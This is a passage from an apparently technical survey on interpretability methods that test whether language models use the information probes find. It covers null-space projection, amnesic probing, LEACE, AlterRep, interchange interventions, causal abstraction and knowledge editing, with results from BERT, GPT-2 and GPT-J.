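A model does not necessarily use everything a probe can read from its layers. For example, a layer may hold a noun's number only because the word embedding contained it and no layer in between removed it. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change the hidden vectors partway through a run, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with that of a normal run.

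The most common test removes a property. If the model needs the subject's number to choose a verb, removing the number from the place where the model uses it should make the model choose the wrong verb more often. Lasri and colleagues require that the decision depend on the property and that the unaltered model already make the decision well. The choice between "goes" and "go" in "The boy that holds the keys [MASK] to the movies" meets both conditions. Lasri and colleagues call the form in which a layer stores a property functional if the model relies on it, and spurious if only a probe does.

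### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a widely used removal method called iterative null-space projection (INLP). It starts from a linear probe with weights θ. Apart from a constant, the probe's answer depends on a hidden vector h only through the product θ · h. The vectors for which this product is zero form the probe's null space, and the method moves every vector to the nearest point in that space:

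P = I − θθᵀ / ‖θ‖²

h′ = P h

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Since θ · h′ is always zero, the probe now gives the same answer for every word.

This example uses four invented vectors with two entries each, and a probe for number with θ = (1, 1). Here, P subtracts the average of a vector's two entries from each entry.

| Word | h | θ · h | h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy | (3, 1) | 4 | (1, −1) |
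| boys | (−1, −3) | −4 | (1, −1) |
| key | (1, 3) | 4 | (−1, 1) |
| keys | (−3, −1) | −4 | (−1, 1) |

The singular and plural of each noun now share a vector, so number is gone, but "boy" and "key" are still different.

In a real model, a new probe can often still predict the property from another direction. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train a second probe on the projected vectors, project again, and repeat until a new probe is no more accurate than always predicting the most common label. Each round removes one direction for a property with two values and up to k directions for a property with k values.

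The method removes only information that a linear probe can recover. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of it to context-free word vectors to remove gender associations. A linear probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a probe with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to remove six properties from BERT-base. They first removed each property from the last layer and counted how often the output step still predicted the right word. The input included the words to be predicted, so the unaltered model was right about 94% of the time.

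| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
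| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last column shows a control in which Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions, because removing hundreds of directions from a vector of 768 numbers would harm almost any model. For coarse parts of speech, performance fell about 4 points after the random removal and 32 after the targeted removal, which is good evidence that the model uses this information. For dependency labels, performance fell 82 points after the random removal and 87 after the targeted one, so the number of directions removed could account for nearly all of the damage.

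In a second control, Elazar and colleagues restored the removed information by attaching a short vector for the correct label to each hidden vector and retraining the output step. Accuracy returned to over 92% for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 73.8%. They think removing so many directions had also removed unrelated information.

Probes identified where phrases start and end well above chance, yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with word prediction after removal (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, especially as the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738. The phrase-boundary result is more persuasive because it shows directly that probes can easily read a property from a layer where word prediction no longer depends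 on it.

Elazar and colleagues repeated the tests with the words masked, which lowered the normal accuracy to about 57%. Removing information about coarse parts of speech reduced it to 33.3%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most on grammatical words. On determiners (such as "the") it fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns it fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. A language has few determiners, so knowing that a word is a determiner narrows the choice much more than knowing that it is a noun. In some sentences, the model replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final", as one would expect if it had lost part-of-speech information.

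They also removed properties from one earlier layer at a time and let the rest of the model run. When the words were visible, removing coarse parts of speech did the most harm at layer 11, although a probe could read them with over 80% accuracy at every layer. When the words were masked, removing them did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. Removing phrase boundaries did the most harm at layers 5 to 7, which may explain why the last layer did not need them.

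Elazar and colleagues contrast the result for visible words with the pipeline account of BERT, which places parts of speech in the early layers. Both can be right, since a model might compute a word's part of speech in early layers and use it only in the late ones.

### Removing fewer directions

INLP often removes far more directions than necessary. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can do better than one that ignores the vectors if, and only if, the average vector is the same for every label. For a property with two values, removing one direction, the difference between the two averages, is therefore enough. INLP instead removes the direction of a probe's weights, which is often somewhat different. The averages then still differ, so the next probe can use the remaining difference, and INLP removes another direction.

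One alternative, mean projection, directly removes the differences between the groups' average vectors. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single such projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the vector space less.

LEACE, the method of Belrose and colleagues, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors:

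r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − E[X])

Here E[X] is the average vector, W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, Q keeps only the directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a two-valued property, LEACE removes at most one direction in the rescaled space (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026).

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the amnesic probing tests with all three methods. Word-prediction accuracy was 94.1% before any removal. The table shows the accuracy after each removal, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

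| Method | Dependency labels | Fine-grained parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the identified ones for two of the three properties, so the test gave no evidence that BERT uses those two. The other two methods removed only 12 to 45 directions. With these methods, removing random directions had almost no effect, while removing the identified ones consistently lowered accuracy. BERT therefore seems to use all three properties, but much less than the original drops in accuracy suggested. For dependency labels, the drop is 7 to 15 points, down from 87. These figures come from a single run.

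Which layers appear to use the information also depends on the removal method. Belrose and colleagues used two methods, INLP and LEACE, to remove coarse part-of-speech information from each layer of BERT-base, with the words visible. INLP removed 360 directions and did the most harm at layer 6. LEACE removed 17, had little effect before layer 8, and did the most harm at layer 11. The LEACE result agrees with that of Elazar and colleagues, who had used INLP but subtracted the effect of random removal.

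Even a minimal removal takes away some information about the word itself, as well as its part of speech. Determiners and nouns are different words, so the directions that separate their averages also help to identify the word. This may cause some of the remaining loss in word prediction, and the random control would not detect it.

### Grammatical number at the noun and at the verb

Choosing a verb form is a more precise test than general word prediction because only one kind of error matters. Lasri and colleagues used INLP to erase grammatical number from the vector of either the subject noun or the blank at one layer of BERT-base. The table shows how many percentage points BERT's accuracy fell.

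| Layer | Number erased at the noun | Number erased at the blank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Above layer 0, removing random directions cost at most one point, so the number of directions can't explain these losses.

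At layer 12, a probe can still recover the grammatical number of "boy" from that word's vector, but the choice of verb cannot depend on it because the output step computes the prediction from the blank's vector alone. At the blank, a probe can recover nearly all of the number information by layer 7, but erasing it does not harm the prediction until layer 9.

At layer 8, erasing number at the noun lowers the score by 4 points, while erasing it at the blank has no effect, probably because several words carry the information by then. If number is missing from the blank, later layers can still get it from "boy" or from a word that has already received it. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers* supports this explanation, since it found that at layer 8 BERT's encoding of number is not tied to any one position when several words signal it. A harmless erasure therefore doesn't prove that the model would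 not have used the information, because the model may have had another source for it.

The losses at the blank also suggest that the erasure was incomplete. Accuracy fell less at layer 12 than at layer 11, even though the output step uses only the blank's vector at layer 12. BERT's output step is not purely linear, so it may be able to use traces of number that linear probes miss.

Lasri and colleagues then tested whether BERT stores grammatical number the same way for nouns and verbs. They erased the directions that probes had found for verbs from the noun, and the directions for nouns from the blank where the verb belongs. Neither erasure hurt BERT's performance, so BERT relies on different directions for the two. The swapped directions are also a stricter control than random ones, because they came from the same procedure and carry number for the other kind of word.

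Their attention cuts also show roughly which layers pass grammatical number along. Cutting the direct link from the blank to the noun lowered the score by about 10 points, and cutting all links to the noun lowered it by up to 40. Cutting attention in any single layer had almost no effect. Cutting the direct link in layers 6 to 10 was enough to cause nearly the full 10-point drop. When all links to the noun were cut, layers 2 to 8 mattered most.

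In the example, "that" or "holds" might receive the grammatical number of "boy" in a lower layer and pass it to the blank in a higher one. The 40-point drop probably overstates how much number information passes through other words, because the wider cut also blocks them from receiving any other information about the noun, including its meaning. Erasing only number information at the noun caused a drop of at most 32 points.

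### Altering a property instead of removing it

Removing a property can only show that a model gets worse. Changing the property to a different value allows a more specific prediction about which mistake the model should make. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, tested this on sentences like the following:

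> The skater the officers love [MASK] happy.

"The officers love" is a relative clause describing "skater". The blank is outside the clause, so the verb must agree with "skater", not "officers". If BERT uses the clause's boundaries to choose the verb, making it treat the blank as part of the clause should lead it to prefer "are".

Their method, AlterRep, uses INLP to find eight directions that distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. It then splits the blank's vector h into a part along those directions and a remainder h_N. The remainder stays the same, and the method sets the sign of the other part. With each direction w scaled to length 1, this gives

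inside the clause: h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w · h| w

outside the clause: h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |w · h| w

where the sum covers the eight directions and α sets the strength of the change. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "boy" is (3, 1), with a remainder of (1, −1) and a number part of (2, 2). Flipping the number part with α = 1 gives (−1, −3), which is exactly the vector for "boys".

All the sentences used to find the directions were in the past tense, in which nearly all English verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects. The directions were therefore unlikely to encode the verb's own grammatical number.

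Probes could detect from every layer of BERT-base whether a word was in a relative clause, but altering this information had the expected effect only in layers 5 to 8. Encoding the blank as inside the clause raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Encoding it as outside lowered this probability, which was only 8% to begin with, by at most 2 points. Among sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the reduction was as large as 16 points.

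The intervention made no significant difference when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause. The grammatical explanation predicts this pattern, which general damage to the vector would be unlikely to produce. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well. In BERT-large, the intervention was effective in layers 12 to 17 out of 24, again in the middle.

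Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues warn that the negative results in other layers are less conclusive, because the later layers are non-linear and might transform an altered vector in ways that a method based on linear probes doesn't account for.

### How reliable the interventions are

Removing a property from a layer can leave some of it behind, and a later layer can rebuild what an earlier one lost. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on the layers above lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The probes lost 17 to 46 points when the removal was from a higher layer.

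Removing a property can also damage other properties, or produce a vector that no sentence would produce. For example, no English sentence contains a "boy" without grammatical number. Altering a property avoids this problem in principle, because a real sentence with the other value usually exists, but a strong alteration can still produce an unrealistic vector. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues used α = 4 and report similar trends for other values. In the two-dimensional example, α = 4 would put the plural version of "boy" at (−7, −9), far from any of the four words.

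Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured the first two problems in BERT. The property to change was the number of the subject, and the property to preserve was the number of the noun just before the blank when that noun was not the subject. They trained separate probes for both on the blank's vector, and used these to check each intervention by two scores between 0 and 1:

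- **Completeness** is how close the probe's prediction for the subject's number comes to the intended one. After an alteration, the probe should be certain of the new value. After a removal, it should give both values a probability of 0.5.
- **Selectivity** is how little the probe's prediction for the other noun changes.

Reliability combines completeness C and selectivity S in a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low:

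R = 2CS / (C + S)

The table gives the scores at the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. RLACE is another linear removal method. The gradient-based method adjusts the vector, within a limited distance, until a non-linear probe predicts the other value. Canby and colleagues tested three versions of it, and the table shows the best one.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
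|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear alteration | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Gradient-based | non-linear alteration | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while the removal methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer. More reliable interventions also tended to have a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. Without intervention, BERT chose the right verb form in 98.6% of sentences, but AlterRep at the last layer made it choose the wrong one almost every time.

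Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its lower and middle layers. This would make it harder to find where BERT uses number by applying a single linear method. Lasri and colleagues found that erasing number at the blank did no harm before layer 9. Other words still carried number, but part of the reason could also be that INLP left non-linear traces of it in the lower layers.

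The low completeness of the removal methods is harder to interpret. With two possible values, a score of 0.33 means that the probe still gives one of them a probability of about 0.83 on average. But the score measures how undecided the probe is, not whether it is right. A probe that confidently picked the wrong grammatical number half the time would get a low completeness score even if the information were gone. This could easily happen, because the probes were never trained on vectors with the information removed. Canby and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and attribute it to the idea of a vector without grammatical number, rather than to any particular method.

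INLP and AlterRep used the same probes in this study, so the directions those probes found were evidently good enough to control BERT's choice. INLP also changed the other noun's number less than AlterRep did. INLP's positive results therefore seem more trustworthy than its negative ones for grammatical number, where it needs relatively few directions. This conclusion doesn't extend to properties like dependency labels, for which INLP removes hundreds of directions.

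### When probing and intervention disagree in newer models

A readable direction can be the wrong one to remove. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both text and images. They wanted to know whether these models use something learned from images when a problem contains only text. For each model, they took the difference between the average vectors for text and for images, scaled it to length 1, and removed that direction v while the model solved written problems:

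h′ = h − α (h · v) v

With α = 1, this is the same projection as one round of INLP, but v comes from averages and not from a probe.

In Chameleon-7B, probing and intervention agreed. A probe for the direction did best at layer 5, and removing the direction there lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on navigation problems but raised it by 5.6 points on evaluating logical expressions. The direction accounted for only about 0.14% of the hidden vectors' squared length after centring, so a model can depend on a very small part of a hidden vector.

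In BAGEL, probing and intervention gave different results. BAGEL has one path for understanding images and another for generating them, both connected to the same language model. Zhang and colleagues calculated a direction for each path. A probe that used only the understanding direction reached an accuracy of 0.73, clearly better than with random directions. But removing this direction did not hurt performance on spatial problems more than on logical ones, whereas removing the generation direction hurt performance on spatial problems by 16.8 points more.

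BAGEL may still use the spatial information in the understanding path. Removing 16 directions from that path lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial problems and 32.3 on the logical ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the spatial information there is mixed with information the model needs for many tasks. The generation direction isn't purely spatial either, since removing it cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 53.6 points.

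They also tested whether training on images created the dependence. Removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a matching architecture, lowered accuracy on the same spatial task by only 2.0 points. This is weak evidence unless the two models share initial weights, because separately trained models can store the same information along different directions. The comparison is more informative for Qwen2.5, because its image model was built from the text model. Removing the direction from the text-only Qwen2.5 model already had a selective effect of 18.5 points.

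### Comparisons across pre-training objectives

The layer-by-layer experiments on parts of speech, grammatical number and relative clauses all used BERT models, so they can't show whether a different pre-training objective would change where a model uses this information. Some intervention studies include models with other objectives, but they don't isolate the effect of the objective.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE on two families of left-to-right models, LLaMA and Pythia. They erased part-of-speech information from every layer, from the bottom up, so that later layers could not rebuild it in linear form. This raised LLaMA-7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69.

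Left-to-right models therefore also depend on linearly readable part-of-speech information. The method changes every layer, so it can't show which layers use this information. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the method raised the error from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 from predicting each token by its frequency alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still do better than that, so some of the damage must have another cause.

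Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, come closer to a comparison by layer. They studied multilingual BERT, five BERT-style models for single languages, and XGLM, a multilingual left-to-right model. They replaced the value of one neuron (a single entry of a hidden vector) with the value it would have had if the subject's number had been different, and measured the change in

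y = p(wrong verb form) / p(right verb form)

A large rise in y means the neuron helps the model choose the right form. The effect for each layer is the average over the 5% of neurons with the largest effects.

Both kinds of model showed one pattern across the layers when the verb directly followed its subject and another when other words came between them. Mueller and colleagues note that an earlier study found the same difference in the English models GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet. So the distance between subject and verb affects which layers matter in models trained with several pre-training objectives.

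Many of the neurons that mattered for agreement in one language also mattered in others in XGLM, but multilingual BERT had little significant overlap between languages. Their different training objectives are one possible reason, but XGLM also has 24 layers to multilingual BERT's 12, about five times as many parameters, and different training text.

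## What layer-wise results can say about mechanisms

Erasing grammatical number from the blank's vector at layer 9 or above harms BERT's choice of verb, which is good evidence that BERT uses number there. This result doesn't explain how the number reached the blank or how BERT turns it into a preference for "goes". A claim about mechanism also has to identify which components compute a value, from which inputs, and which later components use the result.

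A claim about the mechanism in "The boy that holds the keys [MASK] to the movies" might be that a specific attention head copies the grammatical number of "boy" to "holds", another head copies it from "holds" to the blank, and a specific part of the output step then uses it to make "goes" more probable. This example is hypothetical, but the results of cutting attention in the number-agreement study are consistent with a route of this kind.

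### Why a layer is a coarse unit

Each layer of BERT-base has 12 attention heads and a feed-forward network, and all of them act at every token. For the ten tokens of the example sentence, that makes 130 separate additions per layer. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, write out the attention part of a layer in this way, leaving aside the feed-forward network and the rescaling:

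x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + Σ W_h o_h, summed over the heads h

Here x(ℓ) is a token's vector before the layer, o_h is the output of head h, and the weights W_h convert that output into an addition to the vector. A probe receives only the sum of the vector and these additions. If one head adds 3 to the entry for grammatical number and another subtracts 3, the probe's score stays the same even though both heads acted on that entry.

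Residual connections carry information forward, so a probe can find it at layers that did not add it. If a head in layer 4 adds 3 to the vector entry for grammatical number and layers 5 to 8 leave that entry unchanged, a probe can read grammatical number equally well at all five layers.

A layer number also doesn't identify which token's representation holds the information. The tokens GridLoc selected were more stable than the layers it selected, so a claim about where information is located should specify both the layer and the token.

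### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests whether a vector plays a particular part in a computation. It works as follows:

1. Propose an algorithm with an intermediate value, and a location (a layer and a token) where the model might hold that value.
2. Run the model on one input, the source, and save the vector at that location.
3. Run the model on another input, the base, but replace the vector at that location with the saved one. Let the remaining layers finish.
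4. Work out what the algorithm would answer for the base if its intermediate value came from the source.
5. Compare the model's answer with the algorithm's, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, holds their sum at some location, and then adds the third. The base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 6. After the swap, the hypothesis predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Other possibilities predict other outputs:

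| What the location supplies to the output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| Only one of the first two numbers | 9 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | 12 |
| The sum of all three numbers | 15 |

A swap and AlterRep both test for one particular change in the answer, but only the swap inserts a vector from a real input. This vector may still not fit well with the ones around it.

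The same paper uses a small network to show why a probe can't replace this test. The network's three units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k, but the output copies only the middle unit. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but swapping that unit's value never changes the output because the network doesn't use it.

Scores that measure how much each unit contributes to the output have a different weakness, because they can be the same for units that compute different things. In another of the paper's examples, a network adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One unit computes 3 + 4 and another computes 5 + 2, and Integrated Gradients gives both a score of 7. Swaps can distinguish them, because each unit's swapped-in value is the sum of a different pair of source numbers.

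### Entailment and negation in BERT

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) applies interchange interventions to a version of BERT-base that predicts whether a premise entails a hypothesis that differs from it in one word. Holding flowers entails holding plants, but not the other way round. Negation reverses this, so "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers".

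After fine-tuning on a standard entailment dataset, BERT correctly classified 94.4% of the examples without "not" but only 2.2% of those with it. It evidently judged the relation between the two words correctly but ignored the negation. Further fine-tuning on negated examples raised its accuracy on examples with "not" to 90.0%, tested on words that did not appear in the negated training examples.

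A short algorithm solves the whole task:

1. Find the relation between the two words, meaning which of them is more general.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the relation.
3. Return the result.

Geiger and colleagues asked whether the fine-tuned BERT holds the relation from step 1 and uses it as the algorithm does. They considered 36 locations, made up of the classification token, the changed word in the premise and the changed word in the hypothesis at each of the 12 layers. Linear probes could read the relation with high accuracy and selectivity at 34 of these, all except the classification token at layers 1 and 2, so probing hardly narrowed the search.

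Suppose the base is the pair about not holding plants and flowers, and the source is a pair in which "pugs" becomes "dogs". The hypothesis word is more specific than the premise word in the base, and more general in the source. If the swapped vector holds the relation, BERT's answer should change from "entailment" to "neutral". If the source instead has the same relation as the base, the answer should stay the same.

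Testing every pair of examples at all 36 locations would have taken almost 300 million runs, so Geiger and colleagues first tried a random selection of swaps at each location. They then tested all pairs of the 2,678 examples at the most promising location, layer 3 at the hypothesis word, which took about 7 million runs.

BERT did not match the algorithm on the whole dataset, so the researchers searched for subsets in which every swap between two examples gave the predicted answer. The largest had 98 examples, so 9,506 swaps between different examples succeeded. Three others had 63, 47 and 37 examples. The four subsets don't overlap and together cover 9% of the dataset.

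If each swap had produced a random answer, the expected number of matching subsets with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸. However, a swap that changed nothing would still agree with the algorithm whenever the two examples had the same relation, so Geiger and colleagues accepted only subsets in which some swaps changed BERT's answer.

The largest subset involves only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the dataset. The researchers take this as a sign that the subset is a coherent area of meaning and not a random collection. The narrow vocabulary also allows a simpler explanation, in which the vector encodes only whether the hypothesis word is general or specific, without comparing it with the premise word.

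The result doesn't show that BERT departs from the algorithm on the other 91% of examples. BERT might hold the relation at different locations for different inputs, or in only part of a vector, and the search method could have missed larger subsets of examples. If the vector at layer 3 holds the relation, attention in the first three layers must have brought information about the premise word to the hypothesis word, but the swaps also don't show which heads did this.

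### Causal abstraction

The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues gave the method a formal basis. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a value in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. For an algorithm A with an intermediate value S, and a network N with a location L, the condition is

A(base, with S from the source) = N(base, with L from the source)

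for every base and source. The matching has to cover all of the algorithm's intermediate values. The network may have many more connections than the algorithm, provided that they don't upset this correspondence. In the addition example, the location that holds the sum of the first two numbers could also be correlated with the third. A probe might then find the third number there, but the condition rules out its having any effect through that location.

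The paper's main experiment used a harder entailment task with artificial sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". The researchers' tree-shaped algorithm computes how each part of the premise, such as the object phrase, relates to the matching part of the hypothesis, then combines these relations into an answer. A fine-tuned BERT-base scored 88.5% on the test set, compared with 46.3% for an older recurrent network.

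For each phrase in the tree, the researchers tested a simplified algorithm that computes the relation for that phrase and uses it in the final answer. At each location, they ran swaps on a million ordered pairs drawn from 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly. BERT matched the algorithm on a sizeable subset of examples for almost every phrase, while the recurrent network matched it on much smaller subsets. For the object phrase, the best location was layer 4 at the premise's adjective. Probes could detect the same relation at nearly every location tested, but swaps succeeded at only a few.

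This is more informative than a layer profile because it connects a location to the phrases that determine its value and to the decision that depends on it. But the researchers tested each phrase separately, and the matching examples for one phrase may not be the same as those for another. The experiment therefore doesn't show that BERT runs the whole tree on any one input.

The training also made this structure more likely. It included labelled pairs of phrases as well as whole sentences, so BERT had learned to predict the same relations the researchers later looked for. Without the labelled phrases, its test accuracy was only 54.5%. The study is good evidence that BERT can learn such a mechanism, but little evidence of whether masked language modelling produces one.

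### From locations to components

A study of GPT-2 comes closer to describing a full mechanism. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" with the name that occurs only once. Earlier researchers had identified three "name mover" heads near the top of the model that attend to the right name and copy it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, searched for the information these heads receive about whether the right name comes first or second.

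They found it along a single direction in the last token's vector, just below the name movers. Swapping only the part of the vector along that direction reversed the model's average preference between the two names. The direction was close to the one that most affects where the name movers attend, with a cosine similarity of about 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also identified a group of earlier heads that write to this direction, so the account includes both the components that write the value and those that read it.

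The same study shows how a swap along one direction can mislead. Suppose a vector has two entries. The first differs between inputs, but the model doesn't use it. Changing the second would change the output, but it is always 0. The vector is (−1, 0) for the base input and (1, 0) for the source input. Swapping the whole vector gives (1, 0), which correctly leaves the output unchanged.

Now swap only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

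patched = base + (v · source − v · base) v = (−1, 0) + √2 v = (0, 1)

The second entry is now 1, so the output changes. Because the two inputs differ in the unread entry, the swap activates a pathway that is normally inactive. The swap seems to have located a value that the model uses, but the model never uses this vector to tell the two inputs apart.

Makelov and colleagues found this effect inside one of GPT-2's feed-forward networks. Swapping activations along one direction lowered the preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect anything downstream, the drop was only 13.5%. Swapping all of the feed-forward network's activations slightly increased the preference. Whole-vector swaps like those in the BERT studies avoid this problem, but they change everything in the vector at once.

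### Does knowing the location help with editing?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the layer that holds a fact is the best place to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a GPT-style model with 28 layers, completed correctly.

They located each fact by causal tracing. This method adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, restores the original values in part of the model, and measures how far the right answer recovers:

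tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle, and 0.001 after noise is added. If restoring some layers raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5. The researchers restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time.

They then edited the facts with ROME, a method that changes the output weights W of one feed-forward network:

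W′ = W + abᵀ, with a and b chosen so that W′k = v

Here k is a vector that stands for the subject, and v is a vector that makes the model give the new answer. The success of an edit is the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. Hase and colleagues measured it at nine layers for every fact and asked how well different predictors explained the variation:

| Predictor of editing success | Share of variation explained |
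|---|---|
| Tracing effect at the edited layer | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Knowing where tracing located a fact added almost nothing to predictions of how well an edit to that fact would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits worked slightly less well on facts with a larger tracing effect (correlation of −0.13).

The 94.7% calls for some caution because average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation among the other layers for tracing to predict. The researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noised input, which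 is nearly the same problem as tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing measures where the model carries a fact, while editing depends on where a change can override it. Information builds up over many layers, so a strong enough change at one layer may outweigh what the others contribute. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing had suggested that the subject's last token matters, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. They tested simple facts in two GPT-style models, not BERT or grammatical properties.

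Makelov and colleagues explain this more specifically through dormant pathways. They showed that swaps along a single direction can closely imitate ROME's edits in GPT2-XL. The swaps' success scores fell below 0.001 once the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no effect downstream. An edit can therefore create a new route to an answer in a layer that never stored the original fact.

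A successful edit is weak evidence of where a model holds the relevant information. Wang and Veitch tested this with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to choose the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. With a simple edit, changing these heads made the model's answers more truthful and informative than changing 16 random heads. But when they optimized the edit for each set of heads, the random sets often did just as well. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them, none with a high probe score, matched the result of editing the whole model.

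Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, defend the use of location but change how they find it. They agree that tracing a model's output is a poor guide. Their edits based on such methods often did no better than training the whole model. They chose the feed-forward networks that seem to look up a fact, rather than those that later turn it into an answer. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, these networks were in the layers where a probe's accuracy rose fastest.

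Edits to these layers held up better when the researchers asked for the same facts in multiple-choice form, or retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the rest. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' results, since many layers may allow an edit that changes the answer to one prompt, while fewer allow one that still works when the prompt is reworded. A steep rise in a layer profile was useful here, but only together with earlier component-level work on how models recall facts.

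The layer where tracing locates a fact can also change with the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in Paris to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". This is one fact in one model, but it suggests that tracing isn't precise enough to identify a single layer.

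Broader regions seem to be more consistent, even across training objectives. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared left-to-right models with models that write by filling in masked tokens over several steps. Each pair, such as LLaMA-3-8B and LLaDA-8B, had the same size and depth. In both kinds of model, tracing pointed to the feed-forward networks in the early-to-middle layers at the subject's last token. Editing also worked best in roughly this region, though the best layers for editing and tracing differed slightly.

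The effect was weaker and more spread out in the mask-filling models, even when Park and Jo compared facts that both models predicted with similar confidence. Edits worked in both kinds of model when the new answer was a single token, but got much worse in the mask-filling models as answers grew longer. So two models can hold facts in much the same layers and still differ in how they turn those facts into text.

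### Redundancy and removing layers

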